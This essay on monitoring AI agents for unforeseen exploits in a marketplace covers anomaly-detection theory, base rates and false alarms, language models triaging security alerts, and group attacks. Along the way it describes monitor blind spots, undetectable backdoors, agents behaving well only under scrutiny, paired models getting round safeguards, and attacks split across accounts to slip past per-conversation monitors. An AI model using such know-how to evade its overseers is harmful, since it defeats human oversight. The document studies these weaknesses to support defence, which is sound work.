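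An example with one variable shows the effect. Suppose that the gap *x* between an honest agent's successive claims averages one hour and has the density

*p*(*x*) = *e*^(−*x*),

the usual model for events that happen at random at a steady rate. One agent files its next claim after 6 minutes (*x* = 0.1), and another waits 2 hours (*x* = 2). Their densities are 0.905 and 0.135, so the slow agent looks stranger.

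Now suppose the log records the rate, *y* = 1/*x* claims per hour. We convert a density by dividing it by the slope of the transformation, whose size here is 1/*x*². The new density is *x*²*e*^(−*x*), and the fast agent now looks about 60 times as strange as the slow one. A third log might record the share of honest gaps that are shorter than the observed one. Those shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they all have the same density.

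| What the log records | Density for the 6-minute gap | Density for the 2-hour gap | Which looks stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours between claims | 0.905 | 0.135 | The slow agent |
| Claims per hour | 0.009 | 0.541 | The fast agent |
| Share of honest gaps that are shorter | 1 | 1 | Neither |

The three logs contain exactly the same information, and in each case the monitor knows the honest density perfectly.

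Le Lan and Dinh prove that such reversals are always possible under mild conditions. The density must be positive everywhere on a convex space, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then, for any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, one can re-express the data continuously and reversibly so that the density equals the score. The choice of how to write down the data can therefore produce any ranking of the agents from most to least strange. With two or more measures, one can also swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal record without changing the overall distribution.

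The proof covers only continuous data. Much of an agent's log consists of discrete entries, such as tool names, and renaming a tool does not change how often agents call it. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of categories is similarly arbitrary. A returned item may be a common event in a log with one category for all returns and a rare one in a log with a separate category for each product.

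The ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because re-expressing the data multiplies both by the same factor. Suppose the operator guesses that exploiting agents leave 6 minutes between claims on average, which gives a density of 10*e*^(−10*x*). A 6-minute gap is then about four times as probable under the exploit as under honest use, in all three logs. However, this method requires the operator to guess how exploiting agents behave.

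An operator who logs rates and flags low densities implicitly makes a similar guess, that exploits are fast. This weakens Denning's idea that a profile of ordinary use is enough, since the profile works only together with some assumption about misuse. It does not refute the claim about unforeseen vulnerabilities, because the assumption that exploits tend to be fast and repetitive concerns what people who exploit systems want, and an operator can make it without knowing of any particular flaw.

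### Learning from honest examples alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a program trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible for its class of models as the number of training examples grows. The same guaranteed rate must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

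If every combination is allowed, including those that overlap, no algorithm meets this standard. Even when overlap is excluded, detectors built from ordinary fully connected neural networks can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Results are better for narrower problems, such as images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere and that different settings need different detectors.

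The number of possible records in a computer log is finite, but this may not help much. Twenty measures with a hundred possible values each allow 10⁴⁰ different records, and a guarantee that takes effect only after the monitor has seen a large share of them is useless in practice.

Part of the pessimism comes from demanding the same guaranteed rate of learning in every case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) lets the number of examples needed depend on the distributions, and several of the negative results then become positive. For an operator, this would mean that the monitor eventually learns, but nobody can say beforehand how much data it needs.

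Even the positive results don't cover honest novelty. In this theory, new data either comes from the same distribution as the training data or counts as unfamiliar, and the correct response to unfamiliar data is to flag it. The hardware buyer with its 5,000 labels is unfamiliar, so a perfect detector would flag it along with the exploiting agent in case A, and both flags would be correct by the theory's standard. To separate the two, the monitor has to find out why each agent behaves as it does, and the reason, such as the courier's new policy, may not be in the log.

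### Inspecting the agents' programs

An operator might try to avoid these difficulties by inspecting each agent's program before admitting it to the marketplace. The best-known limit on such inspection is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, if that property holds for some programs and not for others.

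Fred Cohen, who studied computer viruses in the 1980s, gave a short argument of the same type. Suppose a perfect virus detector existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". Either verdict would be wrong, so there is no perfect detector.

Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann asked a question closer to the present one, whether an observer who inspects and monitors a robot's program can always tell if the robot will obey a set of formal rules in any interaction with other robots or people. *On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) reports that they reached both theoretical and practical impossibility results.

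All these proofs concern a procedure that must give a correct yes or no for every program and everything it might ever do. Virus scanners fall short of that standard, but they have been useful for decades despite Cohen's proof. A monitor that reads logs has an easier task because it checks what agents have already done. For example, it can add up an agent's payments and refunds to see whether the agent has received more in refunds than it paid. The theorems also allow an inspector to answer "don't know" and turn the agent away.

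Inspecting an agent built on a language model is impractical in any case, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and on whatever text it is given, and nobody can check all the combinations. Nor can anyone tell from the agent's program alone whether it will exploit anything, because that also depends on the marketplace. For example, an agent that splits its returns into single items does no harm where the payment code rounds correctly.

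### What a single run can show

In "Enforceable Security Policies" (2000), Fred Schneider considered a mechanism that sees the steps a program has taken so far, knows nothing else about the program, and can stop it before the next step. He proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which nothing can undo the violation.

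"Refunds never exceed payments" can be a rule of this kind. "Sellers eventually pay every valid claim" cannot, because however long a buyer has waited, the payment might still arrive. An operator can often solve this by adding a deadline. If the rule is "Sellers pay every valid claim within 30 days", it is violated as soon as a valid claim goes unpaid past the deadline. A monitor that only raises alarms is also less restricted than Schneider's mechanism, since it can report a likely violation without being certain.

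A safety property applies to each run separately. In "Hyperproperties" (2010), Michael Clarkson and Schneider dealt with rules that apply only to sets of runs. Suppose a seller's lowest acceptable price is confidential and the operator wants to know whether a buying agent has learned it. If the agent bids $80, the operator can't tell from that bid alone and would need to know what the agent would have bid if the seller's limit had been different.

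In case B, what the monitor can detect depends largely on what it treats as one run. The combined gain of a thousand agents appears in no single agent's record, but the monitor can add it up if it treats the whole marketplace's log as one run. Pooling the records does not help with the confidential price, because the second run never took place. An auditor can supply that run by replaying the episode under changed conditions, as Idowu and colleagues propose. Telling whether two agents coordinated or only reacted alike also depends on a run that never took place, so a passive monitor may be unable to do it however much it reads.

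### Deciding what counts as an exploit

The mathematics rests on the assumption that each record either belongs to an exploit or does not. In practice somebody has to decide, and the written rules may not help. Manheim mentions a collection of cases in which programs met their stated objective in ways their designers had not wanted. One program meant to sort a list returned an empty list, which technically counts as sorted, but nobody would defend that result. A robot meant to move an object on a table moved the table instead, and some owners might have been happy with that.

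Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objectives people give to AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall short of this for several reasons:

- The parties do not think of every circumstance.
- Thinking it all through and writing it down costs more than it is worth.
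- A court could not verify some of the facts that the terms would depend on.
- The parties expect to renegotiate, or to let a third party settle disputes once more is known.
- One party keeps quiet about a gap because raising it would give away private information.

A marketplace's rules have gaps for the same reasons. The first is especially awkward for a monitor of unforeseen exploits, because the same oversight can create a vulnerability and leave no rule about using it. The designers never considered that anyone would return washers one at a time, so they left the rounding rule in the code and wrote no rule about splitting returns.

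People cope with incomplete contracts by relying on unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes still walks around the vase, knowing that breaking it would bring a bill, a bad reputation or at least embarrassment.

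A monitor could use the same sort of knowledge to judge whether other people in the marketplace would object to an agent's conduct if they understood it. A language model trained on much human argument about fairness may often predict the answer. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn against treating such norms as a fixed list. Perhaps nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold urgently needed medical supplies, but people may care very much if the vase is sacred to the patients. They think an AI needs to be able to predict how a particular community would respond, whatever its norms are.

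The California electricity market shows how hard it can be to tell an exploit from honest novelty with a great deal of money at stake. Manheim describes markets in which an optimisation program sets output and prices by criteria the participants know. The owner of power plants or power lines can then schedule maintenance to move prices in its favour. Manheim writes that the energy company Enron did this legally, citing a May 2002 newspaper article.

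Later events make it doubtful that Enron acted "legally" in that market. In October 2002, the former head of its western trading desk pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In 2003, the staff of the US energy regulator concluded that several of Enron's trading strategies had breached general terms against gaming the market. The case is therefore a poor example of manipulation that broke no rule, though it still shows how little a specific rule may reveal. Power plants need maintenance, so a plant closing for it would look ordinary in a log. The general terms covered strategies that nobody had listed in advance, but to apply them people had to judge what the traders were trying to do, and the official findings came well after the crisis of 2000 and 2001.

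A marketplace could adopt a general term of its own and apply it by asking the designers whether they would have allowed what an agent did if they had thought of it. They would presumably reject the washer scheme and accept the hardware buyer's separate labels. But this test gives the operator considerable power. An operator that earns commission on high prices might call it an exploit when agents pool their orders to get a discount, even though the agents' owners would consider that a good way to shop.

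If reasonable people disagree about which cases are real exploits, they will also disagree about a monitor's recall.

### Yampolskiy's case against monitoring

Yampolskiy argues that neither a person nor another AI can monitor advanced AI. He defines monitorability as the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system may display, so that somebody can intervene before they appear. If monitoring in the ordinary sense were impossible, an AI monitor could not detect exploits of unforeseen vulnerabilities, but his argument is about this kind of prediction.

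Many of his arguments depend on that definition. A model may have a skill that nobody notices until some input calls for it. The only way to learn what some complex systems will do may be to run them step by step. He also cites work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change a model's output, that even a person with full access to the model's code cannot find.

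The backdoor result is proven under stated conditions, but much of the rest is informal. For example, Yampolskiy compares the difficulty of running and monitoring an AI at the same time with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which is at best an analogy. He also says that nobody can detect emergent properties in advance "by definition", but this does not show how many dangerous capabilities are emergent in this sense.

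A monitor of agents' actions needs to notice when an agent uses the rounding rule, not predict that an agent will become able to find it. Likewise, even if a backdoor is undetectable before anyone uses it, an agent that somebody triggers through it still has to act to cause harm, and the log may record what it did.

Some of Yampolskiy's points apply to both targets. AI systems can set off events too fast for anyone to stop, there may one day be trillions of agents to watch, and an agent that knows of the monitor may behave well only while it expects scrutiny. These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't prove that monitoring is futile, and Yampolskiy doesn't think it is. He recommends complete logs of what AI systems do, adaptive monitoring, and AI systems that check one another, and he expects such measures to make advanced AI "somewhat safer".

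### When an imperfect monitor is worth having

Defenders of AI monitoring sometimes compare it to an immune system. Immune systems miss some infections and occasionally attack the body they protect, but people are far better off with one. They add that an AI monitor would not share humans' slow reactions and limited attention, which are part of the case against human oversight.

The analogy is a fair reply to anyone who infers from the impossibility theorems that monitoring is worthless. Suppose a monitor in the marketplace has only a 5 per cent chance each day of detecting the rounding exploit. If the days are independent, detection takes 20 days on average. At $200 a day, the marketplace loses about $4,000 in that time, compared with $73,000 if the exploit runs undetected for a year, so the monitor prevents about 95 per cent of the year's loss.

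The result depends on the exploit being slow and repeated. If an agent can take everything in a single transaction, a 5 per cent monitor prevents at most 5 per cent of such losses, and only if the alarm comes before the money leaves. The result also depends on the days being independent, which they may not be. If the exploit falls into a blind spot of the kind that Zhang and colleagues describe, the monitor flags the exploiting agents no more often than honest ones, and waiting longer does not make its alarms more informative. Blind spots therefore limit a practical monitor much more than Rice's and Cohen's theorems, which do not rule out a monitor that makes occasional mistakes.

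The overlap between exploits and honest novelty limits what a monitor can learn from a given log, however intelligent the monitor is. An operator can raise that limit by recording more or combining records, and can cover some blind spots by running several monitors that measure behaviour differently.

Gaps in the rules do less damage if the monitor doesn't have to decide whether anyone did wrong. When it flags the washer returns, the operator can correct the rounding rule the same afternoon and take longer to decide whether the agents' owners did anything wrong. Automatic penalties would be much harder to justify, because the hardware buyer could lose its account for obeying its courier.

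## How many false alarms would such a monitor raise?

A monitor that sometimes flags legitimate new behavior as an exploit can still be useful if it does so rarely enough. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how common exploits are.

### Precision and the base rate

Let *R* be the recall, *F* the false positive rate and *B* the base rate. Out of *N* cases, *NB* are exploits, and the monitor flags *RNB* of them. The other *N*(1 − *B*) cases are harmless, and it flags *FN*(1 − *B*) of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision. *N* cancels, which leaves Bayes' rule:

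precision = *RB* / [*RB* + *F*(1 − *B*)].

Suppose agents in a marketplace run ten million sessions a day, ten of which are exploits, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of exploits but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless sessions. Each day it would raise 9 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 11,000 would be a real exploit.

Lowering the false positive rate, *F*, would help far more than improving recall, since a monitor that caught every exploit would raise only one more true alarm. When exploits are rare, 1 − *B* is almost 1, so half the alarms are real only if *F* falls to about *RB*, which here is nine in ten million.

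Blatant exploits are easier to detect without many false alarms. In the original marketplace of 10,000 agents, a threshold of 3 standard deviations on claim counts would flag about 13 honest agents a day if the counts followed a bell curve. An investigator in case A would have about 14 suspects, including the exploiting agent. A threshold of 100 standard deviations would still catch that agent, with almost no false alarms. False alarms are harder to reduce when exploits resemble honest use, because the operator can't raise the threshold without missing the exploits.

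### Why anomaly detection was little used

People often ignore the base rate when they judge how much a positive result means. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) discusses this mistake in computer security. Its example is a small installation that each day produces a million audit records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions.

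With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises one false alarm a day. Two thirds of its alarms are real if it catches every intrusion, and 58 per cent are real if it catches 70 per cent of intrusions. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 per cent of its alarms are real even if it catches every intrusion.

Axelsson expanded the argument in a 2000 journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, but research on people who supervise power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

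The article also compared published test results with the standard of 1 in 100,000. The statistical anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector in a test for DARPA, the US military research agency, came close, and so did two systems trained on sequences of system calls. But the signature detectors in that test caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them. Axelsson did not conclude that the standard was unreachable, and thought proving that would take as much work as reaching it.

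Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave a broader explanation in *Outside the Closed World*, the 2010 paper that reported how rarely anyone deployed such detectors. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike any of them. Errors also matter more in security than in most other uses of machine learning. A bad book recommendation does a shop little harm, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

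They added that ordinary network traffic varies enormously, that good training data is scarce, and that detectors are hard to evaluate soundly. They also described a "semantic gap", in which a detector flags unusual activity but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. A language model can narrow this gap by investigating the case and explaining its verdict, but that doesn't make a wrong verdict less harmful.

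### How many alerts people receive

Reported alert volumes vary so much that no single figure is typical. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security teams, cites reports of a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, and an estimate of roughly 100 for the median organisation. It notes that no standard benchmark exists.

Citing research by Yang and colleagues, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) report in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that analysts face tens of thousands of alerts a day. Only a negligible fraction of these are from confirmed break-ins. In many others, a rule has correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation.

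Low base rates are still a main cause of alert fatigue, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). Operators often respond by adding exceptions to the rules that raise the most false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist, so past false alarms can leave gaps in what a monitor flags.

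### Adding a second stage

*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an analyst needs about an hour to review one detection. At that rate, 100,000 alarms a day would occupy 12,500 analysts working eight hours each, so an operator would want another program to sort the alarms before analysts review them.

Suppose this second stage keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 8.6 true alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain, raising precision to about 0.85 per cent. A third stage with the same rates would leave 8.1 true alarms and 10 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real.

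These gains depend on the stages not making the same mistakes. The second stage receives only sessions that already looked strange to the first, so its error rate on ordinary sessions is a poor guide to its error rate on these. Suppose that 5 per cent of the first stage's 100,000 false alarms look just as suspicious to the second. The second stage would flag all 5,000 of those and 1 per cent of the other 95,000, leaving 5,950 false alarms. A third stage with the same weakness would still leave about 5,000. The operator gains more from a stage that uses different evidence, such as the courier's notice that explains the hardware buyer's claims.

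### How well language models sort alerts

High scores on small test sets can mislead. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96 of 100 alerts correctly, recognising all 50 attacks and 46 of the 50 false alarms. If it also mistook 8 per cent of the 100,000 false alarms in the example for attacks, analysts would receive 8,000 false alarms for every 9 real exploits.

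Tsegai and colleagues set a more realistic task. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack, and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. For each alert, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to search the logs for evidence and either close the alert or pass it to an analyst. They compared five common ways of organising the model's reasoning, and the model closed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts with each one.

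The model often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. With one method, it closed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search found something. Having the model review its own decisions made the results worse. In one case, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

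In this experiment, all five methods missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent and occurred at the same rates, they would have missed only about 9 alerts in common. The overlap in misses is unsurprising because all five used the same model. However, no harmless alert produced a false alarm from all five methods.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that splits the work among three copies of the model. The first gathers evidence and gives a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first's reasoning, and the third makes the final decision. The third must meet stricter requirements to close an alert than to pass it on. This system caught 96.9 per cent of the attack alerts and passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, or 1.2 per cent. It took 13 seconds and cost 11 cents per alert.

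Those rates are close to the ones assumed for the second stage above, so that assumption is plausible. But the system's 94.8 per cent precision came from a sample in which 18 per cent of alerts were attacks. With the same error rates on the 100,000 alarms in the example, precision would be about 0.7 per cent. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two well-known kinds of web scanning, and the system missed all three alerts from a rarer kind.

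*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) offers better evidence about unfamiliar attacks, although it comes from a simulated company. In the first tests, language models cut false alarms from 33 a day to about 3, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. Canale then added a fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only at high confidence. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and no detected attack was lost in three simulations, but four were lost in three new ones.

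The complete system caught 88 per cent of attacks of the types that Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17 per cent of those of the types he had held back. The language model could not catch most of the unfamiliar attacks because the earlier stages had never flagged them. Further training sometimes did harm. After Canale used reinforcement learning to try to improve a small model, it wrongly closed between 43 and 86 per cent of alerts from unfamiliar attacks, up from 36 per cent. He suspects that the rewards favoured closing any alert that seemed less than 40 per cent likely to be an attack.

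Canale also tried his detectors on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The testers' logins looked like the millions of legitimate logins in which a person used a machine for the first time. Signals for novel behaviour fired 32,000 times a day.

Error rates can also change soon after deployment. Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike, a security company with an interest in the result, tested their model on 42,686 real detections that analysts had labelled. They chose a confidence level at which 98 per cent of the detections the model would close automatically were harmless, but in the following week's data only 90.8 per cent were. General-purpose models without special training did poorly on a sample of 1,000 detections. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised only 47 per cent of the malicious ones, though newer models may do better. The published scores imply that about 60 per cent of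 this sample was malicious, so the precision figures would not apply where real attacks are rare.

### What a more capable monitor can change

A more capable monitor can lower both error rates, but only as far as the overlap between honest and exploiting records allows. Even if its false positive rate is very low, showing this requires many harmless sessions. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless sessions, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. To establish a rate of nine in ten million, the operator would need about 3.3 million sessions known to be harmless, far more than a test with 1,022 harmless alerts provides.

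Progress in AI can also reduce the computation needed to check an alert a second time. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1's overall score on 300 alerts. Checking in stages helps too. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the extra computation required by one of its safety filters from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on what that check flagged.

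Making the monitor more intelligent does not raise the base rate of exploits. If the monitor deters exploits, the base rate falls and so does precision, even though the marketplace is safer. Axelsson expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic in his simulation by ten, one system's recall fell from 62 to 32 per cent at the same limit of ten false alarms a day.

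An operator can reduce false alarms by choosing which sessions to monitor. If only a tenth of sessions involve a refund and all ten exploits are among them, monitoring only those sessions cuts the false alarms from 100,000 to 10,000. But the operator must guess where exploits will occur, and would miss any that occurred elsewhere.

### When low precision is acceptable

Axelsson assumed that a person would respond to every alarm. If the first response is a cheap automatic check or a short delay, the operator can tolerate far more false alarms. A response pays for itself when

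precision × loss prevented > cost of the response.

Suppose responding to a real exploit prevents a $10,000 loss, an analyst costs $50 an hour, and suspending an honest agent does $2,000 of damage. The table uses the 11 cents that Tsegai and colleagues report for the automatic check. Only honest agents count towards the cost of suspension.

| Response | Cost | Lowest precision at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
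| Check by a language model | $0.11 per alarm | 0.001% |
| Review by an analyst | $50 per alarm | 0.5% |
| Suspension of the agent | $2,000 per honest agent | 17% |

The first stage's precision of 0.009 per cent is enough to justify the automatic check but not an analyst's time. The check raises precision to about 0.7 per cent, which is just enough to justify an analyst's review. Suspension has to wait for the analyst's verdict.

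All this would cost about $70,000 a day and confirm 8.7 exploits, or about $8,000 per exploit. That is worth paying to stop an exploit that would take $10,000. The rounding exploit costs the marketplace at most $200 a day, so catching it would be worthwhile only if it would otherwise run for more than 40 days.

A short delay can be even less disruptive. If the marketplace held each flagged refund for the 13 seconds that the automatic check takes, only one session in a hundred would wait, and few owners would notice. After the check, about 1,200 sessions a day would wait longer for an analyst. In a fast market, where prices may move while an order waits, even a brief hold could cost honest agents more than the exploits do.

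*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long an operator should wait before acting on an alarm, because acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Waiting can bring more evidence, but an attacker may keep profiting in the meantime, so it is safer to hold the money while the investigation continues.

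Some honest agents would also trigger more false alarms than others. The hardware buyer's claims may look strange every night, so the monitor could repeatedly delay the same customer while most others never wait. The operator can record the explanation after the first review, but that creates another exception that an exploit could later fit.

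## What changes when several agents act together?

Operators usually check agents one at a time. They test each agent before admitting it, limit what it may do and read its log afterwards. This works only if agents that are safe individually are also safe together, and often they aren't. In case B, the marketplace loses at most 20 cents a day to any one agent, which is hardly worth an investigation, but up to $200 a day to the thousand agents together.

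### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Many companies don't let the same employee both add suppliers and approve payments, because someone with both powers could pay a supplier that doesn't exist. If a company gives these jobs to two agents, an inspector who checks each agent separately will find that neither could pay a fake supplier alone, even though the two could do it together.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may be able to reach it by combining their capabilities. The smallest example needs only three capabilities, two of which together unlock the third. An ordinary graph, where each link runs from one capability to one other, does not show the problem because it cannot express that both capabilities are needed. Checking components one by one therefore gives no formal guarantee about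 the system, however well each one is designed.

There is some evidence that failures happen in practice, although the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean they are common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues with two language models, a capable one with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few. When asked for code with security holes, each model succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

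Several agents acting together can cause harm that nobody intended. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations of buildings and factories in which several automatic controllers each pursued a sensible local goal, such as keeping a room at the right temperature. Between 25 and 45 per cent of the wasted energy and faults came from controllers that failed to coordinate. For example, one controller may heat a space while another cools it, and each one's log would show it doing its job.

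Hammond and colleagues distinguish such emergent behaviour, which no part shows on its own, from mere accumulation. Case B is closer to accumulation, since every agent does the same small thing and the amounts add up. The two payment agents do different things that fit together. A monitor can catch accumulation by totalling the amounts, but to catch a combination it has to understand how the different actions work together.

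### A limit that no agent can see

Manheim describes accumulation with two small models. In one, each agent *i* can move a shared quantity by *α*ᵢ, and pushing it beyond a point *a* does harm. Every *α*ᵢ is smaller than *a*, so no agent can cause the harm alone, but the *α*ᵢ add up to more than *a*.

The other model adds ignorance. Each agent chooses its own *x*ᵢ and cannot see what the others choose. All of them want the same thing, and the result for each is

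*a* + Σ*x*ᵢ if Σ*x*ᵢ ≤ *T*, and *a* − Σ*x*ᵢ if Σ*x*ᵢ > *T*.

Every agent does better by raising its own *x*ᵢ up to the threshold *T*, beyond which all of them suffer. Even agents that are trying to help one another have no obvious way to stay below *T*. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets in separate regions, each seeing only its local stock while the whole population approaches collapse.

Suppose the marketplace's staff can inspect 200,000 returned items a day, and refunds stop for everybody when more than that arrive. On an ordinary day the 10,000 agents return about 150,000 items. If each agent returned 21 items instead of 15, the total would be 210,000 and refunds would stop, even though 21 is only 1.2 standard deviations above an agent's usual number.

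The operator could prevent this by capping each agent's returns. To guarantee that the total never passes 200,000, the cap would have to be 20, which about one honest agent in six would hit on any given day. A cap of 40 would affect almost no honest agents, but it would allow 400,000 returns. A limit on the total can prevent the excess without restricting normal activity, because the total normally varies much less, in proportion, than any one agent's count.

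An operator who knows *T* can write it down as an invariant. But Manheim points out that people often discover such constraints only when something fails. The monitor then has no threshold to check and has to detect that the group is behaving unusually.

### Case B in aggregate

If agents vary independently, their ups and downs mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is then the standard deviation of one agent multiplied by the square root of the number of agents, which gives

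5 × √10,000 = 500 claims a day.

In case B, 1,000 agents file 20 claims each instead of 15, which raises the day's total by 5,000, or 10 standard deviations. An operator who only added up the day's claims would see the exploit immediately, even though each exploiting agent is just one standard deviation above the mean.

Unfortunately, real customers don't vary independently. A holiday or a faulty batch of goods moves many agents' claims in the same direction. Suppose that such shared changes in demand move the total by 5 per cent, or 7,500 claims, on a typical day. The standard deviation of the total is now

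√(500² + 7,500²) ≈ 7,517,

and 5,000 extra claims are only 0.67 of a standard deviation. The exploit disappears into ordinary business. It takes very little to do this, since a correlation of about 0.02 between any two agents' daily counts is enough. The difficulty that Idowu and colleagues raised, of telling coordination from correlation, is therefore serious even when the correlation is too weak for anyone to notice in a pair of agents.

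A monitor that knew which agents to add up would do much better. The table compares the scores, in standard deviations.

| Agents whose claims the monitor adds up | Usual total | Extra claims in case B | Score if agents vary independently | Score with shared demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exploiting agent | 15 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The 1,000 exploiting agents | 15,000 | 5,000 | 31.6 | 6.5 |
| All 10,000 agents | 150,000 | 5,000 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

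If agents act independently, the score of *k* exploiting agents is √*k*, because their extra claims grow in proportion to *k* while the noise grows with its square root. Including honest agents in the group adds noise but no extra claims. Shared demand makes the problem worse, because its effect grows in proportion to the size of the group.

The operator can also adjust for some of the shared demand. If the number of recent orders predicted the day's claims to within half a per cent, the remaining uncertainty would be about 900 claims, and the whole marketplace's score would return to 5.5.

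The distribution of claims across agents can also help reveal an exploit. In an honest marketplace, about 480 agents would file exactly 20 claims on a given day. In case B, about 1,440 do. A 5 per cent rise in demand would raise the honest number only to about 560, so it cannot explain the spike. A monitor that checks each agent separately can't detect this spike. But the spike would spread out if the exploiting agents' claim counts varied as much as those of honest agents.

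### Finding the right group

The monitor has to find which thousand agents' actions to add up, and it can't try every group. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. At a million comparisons a second, checking the pairs takes 50 seconds and the triples take almost two days. The number of possible groups of 1,000 has 1,410 digits.

Every comparison can raise a false alarm, so faster computers would not be enough. With a false positive rate of one in a million, the monitor would wrongly flag about 50 pairs of agents a day, or 167,000 triples.

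The monitor has to form its groups using something other than the quantity it is about to test. If it picks the agents with the most claims, their total will always look suspicious. Even in a marketplace with no exploit, the 1,000 agents with the highest counts on a given day file about 8,800 more claims than 1,000 average agents would, well above the 5,000 extra claims in case B.

One option is to look for a link in the records. If all thousand agents in case B pay their refunds into the same bank account, adding up claims by account shows 20,000 claims for that account, which makes case B look like case A. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a company's fleet of 45 agents, which outsiders are trying to misuse. A hundred attempts come to about two per agent, or 1 per cent of each agent's traffic, which doesn't trigger an alarm set at 3 per cent.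 Grouping the attempts by customer shows that they came from 20 accounts that made exactly five each, which suggests a script.

Links between actions and the agents or people behind them are often missing. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that most organisations currently let agents borrow the credentials of a person or a service account, so the log may not show which agent acted. Each time one agent delegates work to another, it becomes harder to trace an action back to whoever wanted it.

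The other option is to group records by similarity of content, which needs no shared account or name.

### A monitor that remembers other accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor of this type and tested it on computer misuse that attackers had divided among several accounts. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign had already divided their work in a similar way. Brown and colleagues write from the standpoint of a company that provides agents to tens of thousands of users and can refuse any request.

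The researchers first tested an ordinary monitor, a language model that read one conversation at a time. At modest false positive rates, it caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20 per cent of attacks divided among accounts. The divided attacks could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor noticed them. They remained effective enough to solve between 37 and 40 per cent of a set of difficult security exercises.

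Their own monitor keeps a memory, or "state", of what other accounts have been doing. For each new request it works as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier conversations. If one is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
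4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates and in order of their scores.
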